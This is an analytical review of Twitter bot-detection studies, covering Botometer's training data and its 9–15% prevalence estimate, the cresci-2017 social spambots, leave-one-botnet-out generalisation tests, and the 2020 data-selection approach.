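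It doesn't show how well the classifier did on the newer bots, because the older ones may have dominated the average. The team doesn't give the exact mix in the merged set, but one of its mixtures had 2,000 newly labelled accounts and 10,000 from the honeypot data. If bots were equally common in both parts, only one in 36 of the bot-human pairs used to compute the AUC would consist of two new accounts. A classifier could rank those pairs badly and still get a high AUC overall. Across the team's mixtures, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.94.

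The new bots still seemed hard to detect. With the classifier trained on that 2,000-to-10,000 mixture, humans from both sources most often scored around 0.1 and honeypot bots around 0.9, but the newly labelled bots most often scored only about 0.6. The team took this as evidence that the new bots were more sophisticated. However, training on five times as many honeypot accounts would also lower the scores of any bots that didn't resemble them, and some of the accounts labelled as bots that scored around 0.6 may have been people.

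### Which features did the work

The team also trained a separate classifier on each family of features. The user profile family did best, and both it and the content family reached AUCs above 0.9. Each of the other four families exceeded 0.8. So Ferrara and colleagues were right, at least on this data, to rank profile features among the most predictive.

Most of the 1,150 features added little, since the ten most useful were enough for an AUC of 0.9. To rank the features, the team repeatedly took random subsets of 10,000 accounts and measured how much each feature helped the random forest's trees separate bots from humans. The important ones included the sentiment and content of tweets that mentioned the account, the shape of its retweet network, and the characteristics of its contacts. Varol and colleagues noted that many features, especially those based on content and sentiment, were largely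 redundant.

The most useful individual features therefore didn't all come from the two best families. This is possible because a family with many moderately useful features can do well on its own, and a single feature from a weaker family can add information that the others lack.

Varol and colleagues conclude that profile and content data are the most valuable for detecting *simple* bots, which is an important restriction. Hays and colleagues later got 91% accuracy on the honeypot data from a decision tree only two questions deep, in which the account's creation date played a large part. Creation date is a profile feature, so some of the success of profile features may reflect when Lee's team collected its spammers. The ranking of feature families might differ for bots that an operator had kept for years before using them.

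### The people it flagged

At the best threshold, the classifier misclassified 15% of the accounts labelled human and 11% of those labelled bots. The team then reviewed a sample of the disagreements between the classifier and the labels to find their causes.

Some false positives were people who used connected apps to copy their posts from other platforms, such as someone whose Instagram photos automatically appear on Twitter. A person chose the photo, but software published the tweet, with the same wording and format every time. The classifier also flagged unusually active people, who tended to retweet a lot. The team reasoned that retweeting takes less effort than writing, so a person can do it at a rate that looks automated.

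Organisations and promotional accounts were also hard to classify. Several employees may run one account, perhaps with a scheduling tool, so its activity doesn't follow one person's daily rhythm. As with the shop that schedules its posts, whether flagging such an account is a mistake depends on the definition of a bot. The error rates are calculated as if the annotators were always right, so a correct classification counts as an error when the annotators' label is wrong.

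The last group was people who tweeted in more than one language. This was more clearly a flaw in the method, because speaking two languages has nothing to do with automation. The team responded by adding to the public website a classifier that ignored all language-dependent features.

### How 14 million scores became 9% to 15%

To estimate how many of the 14 million accounts were bots, Varol and colleagues tried different score thresholds on labelled accounts, chose the one with the highest accuracy, and counted the accounts that scored above it.

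The threshold with the highest accuracy depends on how common bots are in the labelled data. Suppose a classifier scores 50 bots and 50 humans as shown in the second and third columns below. The last column has nine times as many humans with the same spread of scores, so bots make up 10% of accounts.

| Bot score | Bots | Humans (50) | Humans (450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5 | 35 | 315 |
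| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 4 | 36 |
| Above 0.7 | 22 | 2 | 18 |

With 50 bots and 50 humans, the classifier labels 81 of the 100 accounts correctly at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 80 at 0.3 and 70 at 0.7. With 50 bots and 450 humans, the same classifier labels 433 of the 500 accounts correctly at 0.5 and 454 at 0.7. Someone who chose 0.5 on the balanced data and applied it to the larger group would flag 91 accounts and report that 18% were bots. Someone who chose 0.7 would flag 40 and report 8%. The true share in the larger group is 10%.

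Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, called this kind of estimate circular, since choosing the right threshold requires already knowing the share of bots. Nearly half of the honeypot accounts were bots, far more than Varol's team found on Twitter, so its thresholds may have been too low. False positives may also have inflated the estimate. A classifier that flags 15% of humans as bots would give an estimate of 15% on a site with no bots. The false positive rate among the 14 million was probably lower than in the hand-labelled sample, which had an unusual number of hard cases, but even a few per cent would account for a large part of the estimate.

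The team repeated the calculation with classifiers trained on different data. The one trained only on honeypot accounts estimated that 9% of the accounts were bots, or about 1.3 million. Classifiers trained only on the new labels gave estimates as high as 15%, or 2.1 million. Training on mixtures of the two datasets gave estimates in between.

The honeypot classifier was trained on blatant spammers, so a bot with some human habits would get a middling score, below the threshold, and count as human. The new labels included such bots, so a classifier trained on them flagged more of the accounts with middling scores. Varol and colleagues therefore saw 9% as the conservative estimate. They added that even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could fool the annotators and be labeled human in the training data.

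That is possible, but the annotators could also have erred in the other direction. If they labelled busy promoters and business accounts with scheduled posts as bots, the classifier would have learned to flag such accounts across Twitter, inflating the estimate. The 9% and 15% figures come from two sets of labels, and the range between them leaves out uncertainty about the labels, the threshold and the classifier's mistakes, so they aren't limits like the ends of a confidence interval. The team acknowledged part of this, writing that such estimates depend heavily on how bots are defined and how sophisticated they are.

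Varol and colleagues compared their range with an estimate of 5% to 8.5% that they attributed to a 2014 Twitter filing, but those two figures measured different things. According to Marketing Week's *Twitter admits 8.5% of its users are bots* (2014), the 8.5% were active users with apps that contacted Twitter's servers automatically. The 5% came from Twitter's estimate that false or spam accounts made up less than that share of its monthly users. Marketing-Interactive reported that Twitter had objected to the word "bots" for the larger group. An app that fetches new tweets for its owner needn't post anything, so the 8.5% figure couldn't confirm or contradict Varol and colleagues' estimate.

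Others soon applied the estimate to all of Twitter. Axios' *Almost 48 million Twitter accounts are bots* multiplied the upper figure of 15% by all 319 million monthly users, although the study covered only English-language accounts that tweeted at least once a day on average. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) still gives 9–15% as the share of "Twitter users" that are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil noted that Botometer itself later used 15% as the assumed share of bots when converting a score into the probability that an account is automated.

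### Who follows and retweets whom

The team also studied how accounts with different scores interacted. It collected 46 billion follow links, 7 billion of them between accounts in the sample, and used scores from the classifier trained on the merged data.

Accounts with low scores, presumably humans, mostly followed other low scorers. Their followers were also mostly low scorers, with a second, smaller group scoring around 0.5. High scorers mainly followed and attracted other high scorers, though some had human followers as well, which the team attributed to harmless bots such as those that share news. Humans were more likely to be followed back. For most high scorers, fewer than 20% of the accounts they followed returned the follow, as expected of bots that follow strangers at random. A few had nearly all their follows returned, possibly because they belonged to botnets whose members follow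 each other.

Accounts scoring above 0.8 tended to retweet each other, but they mentioned accounts scoring around 0.5. Accounts between 0.5 and 0.7 retweeted humans without mentioning them, and the team suggested that these accounts couldn't hold a meaningful conversation. Humans sometimes retweeted bots but rarely mentioned them.

Varol and colleagues described the accounts with middling scores as sophisticated bots, but unusual humans also get middling scores, and the team's accuracy was lowest in that range. The finding that sophisticated bots follow humans might therefore partly reflect unusual people following their more ordinary friends. The scoring method may also partly explain the retweet pattern. The friends features describe the accounts that a user retweets and mentions, so an account's contacts affect its score, and accounts that retweet each other may get similar scores as a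 result.

### Three clusters of bots

Finally, the team used an algorithm to group accounts that had similar values on the 100 most important features, ignoring the accounts' labels. The team settled on ten clusters and inspected a random selection of accounts from each. Six clusters were mostly human and differed in how people used the site. In one, people talked with friends, and in another they did little but retweet. A seventh mixed humans, cyborgs and sophisticated bots, which the features evidently couldn't separate.

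The remaining three had high average bot scores, and the manual inspection found many bots in each. The first contained legitimate-looking accounts that promoted themselves, such as recruiters and porn actresses. The second consisted of spam accounts that posted constantly and had few followers. Accounts in the third used automated apps to share their YouTube and Instagram activity or post links to news articles.

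The team conceded that some accounts in the third cluster might belong to real people who had stopped using Twitter but whose apps kept posting. The classifier's false positives also included people who copied their posts from other platforms. Whether such an account counted as a bot or a wrongly flagged human depended on a judgment that a volunteer made in about half a minute.

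## Tests on unseen kinds of bot: social spambots (2017) and leave-one-botnet-out (2018)

Varol and colleagues' volunteers judged accounts one at a time, and some bots are very hard to recognise that way. In the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, one of the runners-up hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts to publicise his policies. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) studied these accounts and two similar groups, which they called social spambots. They measured how many of them Twitter, paid human judges and existing detectors could catch.

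A year later, another team tested for the same problem more generally. They trained a classifier on every kind of bot in a large collection except one, then checked whether it recognised the missing kind.

### The social spambots

The Rome accounts had complete profiles with stolen photos and made-up biographies. They had thousands of followers and friends, most of them real people, and posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotes, songs and YouTube videos. But whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Dozens of people tried to talk to them, and according to a companion paper, *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), nobody got a reply.

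The other two groups were advertisers. One promoted Talnts, a phone app for hiring writers, photographers and other artists. Its accounts mostly posted harmless messages, but now and then told a particular person to buy the app's VIP version. The other group posted links to products on Amazon between ordinary tweets.

To label the bots, the team collected every account that had retweeted the candidate, used the Talnts hashtag or posted the suspicious Amazon links. It then looked for behaviour the accounts shared, rather than judging each one separately. It certified 991 of the candidate's retweeters (about half) as bots, along with 3,457 Talnts promoters and 464 Amazon spammers. Two postgraduate students annotated the retweeters and the Amazon accounts, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.35 respectively, and a doctoral student settled their disagreements. The Amazon labels are therefore less certain,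 though the kappa may be low partly because only about one in ten accounts in that group did not qualify as bots.

To collect human accounts, the team sent a simple question to random Twitter users, checked the replies by hand, and kept the 3,474 users who answered. These replies are stronger evidence that an account is human than most human labels rest on. However, the method selects people who reply to strangers, and Hays and colleagues later found an earthquake-related artefact in this group. The team published all these accounts, along with some older spambots and bought followers, as a dataset now called cresci-2017.

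### What Twitter and human judges missed

Cresci and colleagues left the accounts alone for years and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

| Group | Accounts | Still active | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Rome retweeters | 994 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts promoters | 3,457 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Amazon spammers | 467 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Older spammers from another study | 1,000 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
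| Accounts posting scam links | 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought followers | 3,351 | 25.4% | 73.5% |

Age doesn't explain the difference, since the scam accounts were younger than most of the social spambots and Twitter still suspended nearly all of them. Cresci later summarised the result as Twitter removing 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones, but most of the older bots it removed were bought followers, and the older spammers, which dated from 2009, mostly survived too. Suspension depends on Twitter's rules as well as its ability to detect bots. Twitter may have known that some accounts were automated and decided that retweeting a politician or advertising an app was no reason to remove them.

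The team then paid people on CrowdFlower, a site for hiring online workers, to classify 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. The workers all used Twitter and had to answer more than 70% of the test questions correctly. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The job produced 13,284 answers from 247 people and cost $410.

The workers recognised 92% of the genuine accounts and 91% of the older spambots, but only 24% of the social spambots. The 91% is partly a result of the design, because the test questions included easy examples of older spambots and screened out workers who couldn't spot them. The workers mistook 8% of the genuine accounts for bots, so they flagged social spambots only about three times as often as genuine accounts.

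Cresci and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They misread the value for the older spambots, 0.007, as evidence that the workers rarely agreed on these accounts even though the majority was usually right. Every account in this group was a bot, and if the workers' mistakes fall on such accounts at random, kappa is zero however rare the mistakes are. If each worker independently recognises 81% of the bots, the majority of three is right about 91% of the time and any two workers agree on 69% of the accounts (0.81² + 0.19²), but kappa is still zero.

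The 24% matters for every dataset that people labelled by viewing one profile at a time, including the 3,000 accounts of Varol and colleagues, because the annotators may have labelled many bots like these as human. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, repeats the finding that crowd workers miss social spambots, yet describes crowdsourcing as an effective way to build labelled datasets.

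### What the detectors caught

The team described two test sets for the detectors, one containing the Rome bots and the other the Amazon bots, each with an equal number of genuine accounts. The comparison left out the Talnts promoters.

| Method | Recall, Rome | F1, Rome | Recall, Amazon | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower workers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| BotOrNot | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
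| Chao Yang's classifier | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Clustering on 126 features | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Clustering on 7 features | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Digital DNA | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Cresci and colleagues called BotOrNot's results on both sets "rather unsatisfactory", but it caught 95% of the Amazon bots. Its F1 on that set looks mediocre mainly because humans outnumbered bots. BotOrNot's published figures are consistent with each other only if its tests contained several humans for each bot, and F1 falls when bots are rarer. With equal numbers of humans and bots, a recall of 0.95 and BotOrNot's false positive rate of about 8% would give an F1 above 0.9, similar to the two best methods.

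BotOrNot probably did much better on one group than on the other because its training bots still came from the honeypots, which had caught many advertisers but would have missed accounts that only retweeted a politician.

Chao Yang (not the Yang who worked on Botometer) had designed a classifier for spammers that change their behaviour to avoid detection. Its features describe an account's contacts, the timing of its tweets and its level of automation. The classifier did badly on both groups, so these bots had not changed in the way its designers expected.

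The two clustering programs are unsupervised, which means that they group similar accounts without using labels. The one with 126 features took 95 of them from the text of tweets, which was little help against bots that posted popular quotes and retweeted real people. The one with seven features counted things like links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. At first it put every account in the same cluster. It worked only after Cresci's team tried other settings and then replaced part of the algorithm, so its recall of 0.94 probably overstates how well it works. Still, seven ordinary features were enough to separate these bots from people once a program compared the accounts with each other instead of with old spammers.

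### Catching bots by their similarity

Cresci and colleagues' main argument for studying groups of accounts was that an operator can make each bot look human, but a large group of bots that share a goal will still tend to behave alike. Their own method, from *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2016), turns an account's history into a string of letters that they call digital DNA. In the 2017 version, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Twitter released at most 3,200 tweets per account, which limited each string to 3,200 letters.

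Five invented accounts might have these strings:

| Account | Latest 12 actions |
|---|---|
| 1 (bot) | CAATAATAATAC |
| 2 (bot) | TTAATAATAATA |
| 3 (bot) | AATAATAATACA |
| 4 (person) | ACCATCATTACA |
| 5 (person) | CTTACACCATTC |

The bots mostly post two quotes and then retweet the candidate. A program finds the longest unbroken run of letters that any two accounts share, then any three, and so on. Accounts 1 and 3 share a run of 11 letters, and all three bots share one of 10 (AATAATAATA). The longest run that any four accounts share has three letters (TAC), and all five share a run of two. The length drops most between three accounts and four, so the program labels the three accounts that share the 10-letter run as bots. It needs no labelled examples.

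In the real data, 400 of the Rome bots shared a run of 774 actions, while the genuine accounts had very little in common. The program caught 963 of the 991 Rome bots and wrongly flagged 18 people. It caught 398 of the 464 Amazon bots and flagged nobody by mistake.

These results are impressive, but the test favoured the method. The team had labelled the bots by looking for similar accounts, so a bot that behaved unlike the others was less likely to be in the test. The humans in the test were random Twitter users. The candidate's real supporters would have been harder to tell from the bots because they retweeted him too, but the team left out the half of his retweeters that it hadn't certified as bots.

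Digital DNA's results also depend on what the letters represent. In the 2016 analysis, when Cresci's team used letters for the content of tweets, such as links and hashtags, instead of the type of tweet, the Amazon bots barely differed from people. So someone still has to decide which behaviour to measure, much as with a feature-based classifier.

Cresci and colleagues also tried the method on samples of 5,000 accounts in which only 1% to 10% were bots, and it did worse as bots became rarer. They mainly intended it for groups of accounts linked to one event, such as everyone who retweets a hashtag, where bots may be common. It can't check a single suspicious account unless the user first collects other accounts to compare it with.

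Other group methods look for different kinds of similarity. One by Viswanath and colleagues compares the join dates and follower counts of a group's Twitter accounts with the usual distributions. It can show that something is wrong with a group, but not which accounts are responsible. *RTbust* (2019) labels accounts as bots if they belong to a large group with the same suspicious timing pattern.

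Cresci acknowledged two unsolved problems with group methods. Small groups of loosely coordinated bots may leave too little evidence, and highly coordinated people may look automated. For example, a group method could easily misclassify paid trolls as a botnet.

### Leaving one botnet out

The Rome and Amazon results came from detectors with different features and different training data, so they can't show how a single classifier's performance changes on an unfamiliar botnet. *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly. Its dataset contained more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes. The largest classes were 700,000 accounts that the detection service DeBot had flagged for correlated timing, 500,000 "Bursty" bots that posted a few links to blacklisted sites and went silent, and 357,000 bots that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. The smaller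 classes included the groups in cresci-2017, bots from honeypots, and accounts that had attacked the journalists Brian Krebs and Ben Nimmo in August 2017.

To collect human accounts, the team started from one real user and followed links to that person's friends, their friends, and so on for up to four steps. It checked the first level by hand and assumed that real people seldom follow bots. This method found more than a million English-speaking users.

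The classifiers used 30 features from profiles and tweets, such as the ratio of friends to followers, the number of different hashtags and how much an account's tweets differ. The team left out data on who follows whom because Twitter made it slow to collect.

For the first, conventional test, the team took at most 30,000 bots from each class, about 105,000 in all, and added an equal number of humans. It trained classifiers on 70% of the accounts and tested them on the rest. The best of five standard algorithms classified about 97.8% of accounts correctly, and a random forest about 97%. However, the three largest classes supplied some 90,000 of the bots, so a classifier could do badly on most of the small classes and still get a similar score.

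The leave-one-botnet-out test, which gave the paper its name, removes that imbalance:

1. Draw 500 accounts at random from each class that has enough of them, and an equal total number of humans.
2. Train a classifier on 70% of these accounts, with every class included, and test it on the remaining 30%.
3. Remove one class from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
4. Test the new classifier on the accounts of the missing class.
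5. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times for each class, with new random samples.

With every class in the training data, average accuracy was about 94%. On the class left out, it was 57.5%. The results for single classes were much more uneven than the average suggests. The classifier still recognised 98% of the Bursty bots without having trained on them, but only 49% of the Rome retweeters, 2% of one group of job-offer spammers and 0.7% of the Talnts promoters. (The paper's text swaps the descriptions of the Rome and Talnts groups, but the class sizes show which is which.)

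The 94% and the 57.5% aren't quite comparable. The 57.5% is a recall, because a left-out class contains only bots, so it doesn't measure how many humans the classifier flagged. The 94% hardly varies from class to class, which suggests that it covers all the test accounts, including humans.

Some of the classes also overlap. The general class of fake followers has 721 accounts, the same as the three vendor classes combined (33, 64 and 624). When the balanced test left out the general class, the classifier detected 87% of it, but many of the same vendor's bots were still in the training data. Average recall on unseen bots would be 52% if the general class and the large vendor class were excluded.

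The 98% for the Bursty bots is less surprising given that these bots had no followers, while every human after the first was in the sample because someone followed them. One feature, the number of seconds an account was active, was included specifically to catch bots that tweet right after registration and then stop. Echeverría had helped discover the Bursty bots, so they influenced the classifier's design even when they were missing from its training data.

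### How many examples the classifier needs

Echeverría and colleagues then returned a few bots from the missing class to the training data and measured recall on the rest of that class. They repeated this 50 times for each class. Because they used one random sample of the collection, the starting values differ slightly from those in the main test.

| Class | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
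|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talnts promoters | 0.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Job-offer spammers | 4.0% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rome retweeters | 64.9% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Honeypot bots (probable row) | 33.7% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 69.6% |

Average recall across all 13 classes rose from 58% with no examples to 92% with 256. This comparison measures the gap more fairly than the one with 94%, because both figures cover the same kinds of bot and exclude humans.

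The paper says that recall barely improved for the honeypot bots, and in the row with that label it rises only from 80% to 84%. But the labels of the last three rows seem to be off by one letter, in which case that row describes the accounts that attacked Nimmo. Recall for the honeypot bots would then have risen from 34% to 70%, the lowest final figure of any class. This reading fits the paper's statement that the honeypot bots were difficult to classify. It also fits the paper's map, which places accounts with similar features close together and shows the honeypot bots mixed in with real users, while the Star Wars and Bursty bots form separate clusters.

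### Botometer on the same bots

The team also used Botometer, the renamed BotOrNot, to score up to 1,000 accounts from most of the classes. Only 2.75% of the Bursty bots and 7.7% of the DeBot accounts scored above 0.5. The share was only 28% for the honeypot bots, although BotOrNot's first training bots had also been caught with decoys.

Botometer detected most of the social spambots, giving scores above 0.5 to 92% of the Rome retweeters, 94% of the Amazon spammers and 99% of the Talnts promoters. In the 2017 study it had detected only 21% of the Rome group. The most likely reason for the change is that its developers had since added the published cresci-2017 accounts to the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because Echeverría and colleagues could collect only 551 of the Rome bots.

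Some of the low scores may reflect doubtful labels. DeBot is itself a detector, so a disagreement between it and Botometer doesn't show which is wrong. Botometer also gave low scores to most of the bots that human annotators had identified, including all 26 with more than nine million followers. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), which sorted accounts into similar follower bands, found that BotOrNot matched the labels from the study's four annotators on only 43% to 59% of accounts. The annotators were unanimous on 81% to 96%, but unanimity doesn't guarantee a correct label, as the CrowdFlower workers' results with social spambots show.

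Cresci and colleagues, writing in 2023 with two of Botometer's developers, argued that it is unfair to judge a detector by a definition of "bot" that it wasn't built for, but accepted that testing generalisation requires different kinds of bot. Their objection is partly fair for DeBot's accounts, but the Bursty bots were automated by any reasonable definition, and Botometer, a public service for finding bots, gave them an average score of 0.04. These bots posted so little that most of Botometer's timing and content features would have had almost no data. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) notes that these scores came from Botometer's version 2, and that the developers addressed the problem in version 3 by changing how they selected training data.

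### Weak features or narrow training data?

For most of the classes, narrow training data is the better explanation. When Echeverría and colleagues trained a classifier only on Talnts promoters and humans, it separated them with 99.5% accuracy using the same 30 features. The features could therefore distinguish the promoters from humans, but the classifier had not learned to do so from other bots. Botometer's improvement on the Rome bots also supports this explanation, if new training data caused it.

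Cresci's team put more weight on bots becoming better at imitating people. That may well explain why the CrowdFlower workers missed the bots, but it doesn't explain the leave-one-out results. The classifier missed the old-fashioned job-offer spammers almost as completely as it missed the Talnts promoters, but recognised about half of the Rome retweeters. A left-out botnet's resemblance to the other classes seems to have mattered more than how human it looked.

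The honeypot bots are the best evidence that the features are weak. A classifier trained only on these bots and humans was right 91% of the time, the lowest figure for any class. In the mixed test, nearly a third of them went undetected even after training on 256 examples. More examples might help, but features computed from one account at a time may not distinguish these bots from people. Wrong labels could produce the same result, since the decoys used to collect the bots can also catch real people.

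The fast recoveries are also limited evidence about the features, because a classifier can learn to recognise a botnet from a quirk that the next botnet may not share. Echeverría and colleagues include the user's ID number among their features, for instance. Twitter assigned these numbers roughly in order of registration, and the Star Wars bots all had IDs in the same range. If the classifier used that range, it would need only a handful of examples to find the other Star Wars bots, but it would learn nothing from them about bots in general.

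In that sense the two explanations overlap. Adding more botnets to the training data makes it more likely that a new one will resemble one already included, but training on 12 other classes was not enough to detect the Talnts promoters. Features that stay informative from one botnet to the next would help more, and the shared behaviour that group methods look for may be one of them. Another option is to train a specialised classifier for each kind of bot.

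More recent detectors that add network data to account features still have trouble with unfamiliar accounts. *BSG4Bot* (2024) trained four detectors on one community in a large Twitter dataset and tested them on nine others, where the best averaged 81% accuracy. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) ran a similar test with ten communities from another dataset. It found that supervised detectors overfitted to their training community, and that first training on tasks that need no bot labels improved results on the other communities. These tests are probably easier than leaving out a botnet, because communities from the same dataset share a collection method and labelling rules, and may contain bots from the same operator.

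Even when 32 examples are enough, someone has to find and label them first. Cresci's team came across the Rome bots during an election campaign, and Krebs and Nimmo had lists of bots because the bots had attacked them. Until someone finds and labels examples from a new botnet, a classifier may miss nearly all of it.

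## Two attempts at better generalisation (2020): selected training data and specialised classifiers

Botometer's developers had dealt with unfamiliar bots by adding newly labelled examples to the training data. In 2020 they published two alternatives. The first trained a classifier on fewer datasets, chosen for how well the resulting classifier performed on other datasets. The second trained a separate classifier for each kind of bot. Both went into service that September, the first as BotometerLite and the second as version 4 of Botometer.

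### Version 3: one forest with more data

The developers compared both alternatives with version 3, which had been running since May 2018. They had trained version 1 only on the honeypot accounts, and version 2 also on the accounts that Varol's volunteers labelled. For version 3 they used eight datasets. The new ones included about 18,000 accounts that posted links to scam sites, fake followers that the team had bought, some 5,900 celebrity accounts as additional examples of humans, and the cresci-2017 dataset.

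Yang and colleagues also raised the number of features to 1,209. Some of the new ones help detect accounts that delete tweets to hide how much they post. For example, if an account's total works out to one tweet a day over five years, but it has recently been posting 500 a day, it has probably deleted many tweets.

The additions raised the cross-validated AUC from 0.95 to 0.97 without making the classifier noticeably worse on older bots. Accuracy was still generally lower on datasets the team left out of training, and the classifiers generalised better to unfamiliar humans than to unfamiliar bots.

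Version 3 also introduced the "complete automation probability", which allows for the fact that most accounts are human. It comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / [P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × P(human)]

S is the account's score. P(S | bot) and P(S | human) describe how common that score is among bots and humans in the training data. The team set P(bot), the share of bots on Twitter, to 15%, the upper estimate of Varol and colleagues.

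Suppose 6% of the labelled bots and 1% of the labelled humans score about 0.8. If 15% of all accounts are bots, the probability that an account with this score is a bot is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0085), or 51%, even though the score is six times as common among bots as among humans. If only 5% of accounts were bots, the probability would be 24%.

This makes a score more useful to someone deciding what to do about an account, but it doesn't help detect unfamiliar kinds of bots. If most bots of a new kind score 0.2, as humans do, the formula will give them a low probability of being bots.

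### Twenty features from the profile

The first attempt began with a drastic cut in features. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, used only 20, all from the account's profile:

| Kind of feature | Features |
|---|---|
| Counts | tweets, followers, friends, likes given, public lists that include the account |
| Rates | each of those five counts divided by the account's age in hours |
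| Yes or no | default profile design, background image, verified status |
| Lengths | screen name, display name, description |
| Digits | number in the screen name, number in the display name |
| Other | ratio of followers to friends, screen-name likelihood |

The main benefit was speed. Botometer needed an account's recent tweets and mentions, which Twitter let each registered program request for at most 43,200 accounts a day, compared with 8.6 million a day for profiles. Every tweet came with its author's profile, so researchers who had already collected tweets needed no further requests. The profile dated from the moment of collection, so they could also score accounts as they had been during a past election. On an ordinary desktop computer, the classifier could process almost 900 million tweets a day, more than the 500 million or so that Twitter users were posting.

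The team left out the account's age because it partly reflects when researchers collected a dataset, and because adding it made the classifier less accurate. But the features still contain some information about age, since a count divided by the matching rate equals the age. For example, an account with more than 10,000 tweets and fewer than 0.5 tweets an hour must be over 20,000 hours old, and a tree can pick out such accounts with two splits.

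Screen-name likelihood measures how much an account's screen name resembles a random string. Twitter allowed 63 characters in these names (52 upper- and lower-case letters, ten digits and the underscore), so there are 3,969 possible pairs of neighbouring characters. The team counted how often each pair occurred in more than two million real screen names. The likelihood of a name is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its pairs.

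Take two invented names, "maria" and "xq7Zk", with invented frequencies:

| Name | Frequencies of its four pairs | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| maria | ma 0.8%, ar 1.0%, ri 0.6%, ia 0.5% | 0.70% |
| xq7Zk | xq 0.002%, q7 0.003%, 7Z 0.001%, Zk 0.004% | 0.0022% |

The first name is about 300 times as likely as the second by this measure. The geometric mean here is the fourth root of the product of the four frequencies. The product alone would shrink with every extra character and make any long name look random. This feature can catch bots with randomly generated names, but not bots whose names come from a list of real ones. It may also make a person who chose initials and a few digits look like a bot.

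With so few features, the team could check whether each one raised or lowered the scores. Long screen names, many friends and fast growth in friends made an account look more like a bot. Many followers, many likes given and verified status made it look more human. An operator who knows this can easily change several of these features, and none of them shows whether accounts are acting together.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

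The team gathered 14 labelled datasets with 94,124 bots and 43,396 humans. Some contained only bots or only humans, so for this analysis the team combined them into 11 sets that had both. The team then trained a random forest on one set, tested it on another, and arranged the AUCs in a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

Some AUCs were very high, but no training set gave good results on all the other datasets, and some AUCs were below 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier has learned a pattern that is reversed in the test dataset. If the AUC is 0.4, reversing every verdict would raise it to 0.6.

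Yang's team suggested that, besides inconsistent labelling, the small number of features might be responsible, because 20 features describe only a small part of what an account does. A matrix made with those 20 features can't show which explanation is right.

The matrix was also asymmetric. Most classifiers did well on a set of self-declared bots and verified humans, but a classifier trained on this set would not necessarily do well on others. Across the datasets, the correlation between how easy a dataset was to classify and how useful it was for training was only 0.18. With so few datasets, even a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the clearest examples of bots make the best training data.

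A more powerful algorithm was unlikely to solve the problem, because a random forest already classified its training accounts perfectly, even in the datasets where bots and humans were most alike. The team therefore kept the random forest and changed the training data.

### Choosing among 247 training sets

The candidates were the eight datasets used for version 3. Each could be included or left out, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Nine of these lack either bots or humans, so the team trained a forest of 100 trees on each of the other 247.

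The team then ranked the 247 classifiers in six tests. One was ordinary cross-validation, and four measured AUC on datasets that were not used for training. The last measured how closely a classifier's ranking of 100,000 random, unlabelled Twitter accounts matched Botometer's. The team multiplied each classifier's six ranks together and chose the classifier with the smallest product.

The purpose was to find a classifier that did well in every test, but multiplying ranks doesn't ensure this. A classifier that came tenth in all six tests would have a product of 1,000,000 and lose to one that came first in five and 200th in the sixth, which would have a product of 200. Adding the ranks would put the consistent classifier ahead, with a total of 60 against 205.

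The winning model was trained on five of the eight datasets. Its training data excluded the honeypot accounts, the accounts with scam links and the bought followers.

| Test (AUC) | Botometer version 3 | 20 features, all eight datasets | 20 features, selected five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
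| gilani-17 (accounts labelled by four students) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| cresci-rtbust (Italian retweeters) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The last two columns are the best evidence for data selection, because only the training data differ between them. Removing three datasets improved every result, most of all on the midterm accounts. Almost four-fifths of the bots in the full training data came from the honeypots and the scam-link group, so a forest trained on everything mostly learned to recognise those bots.

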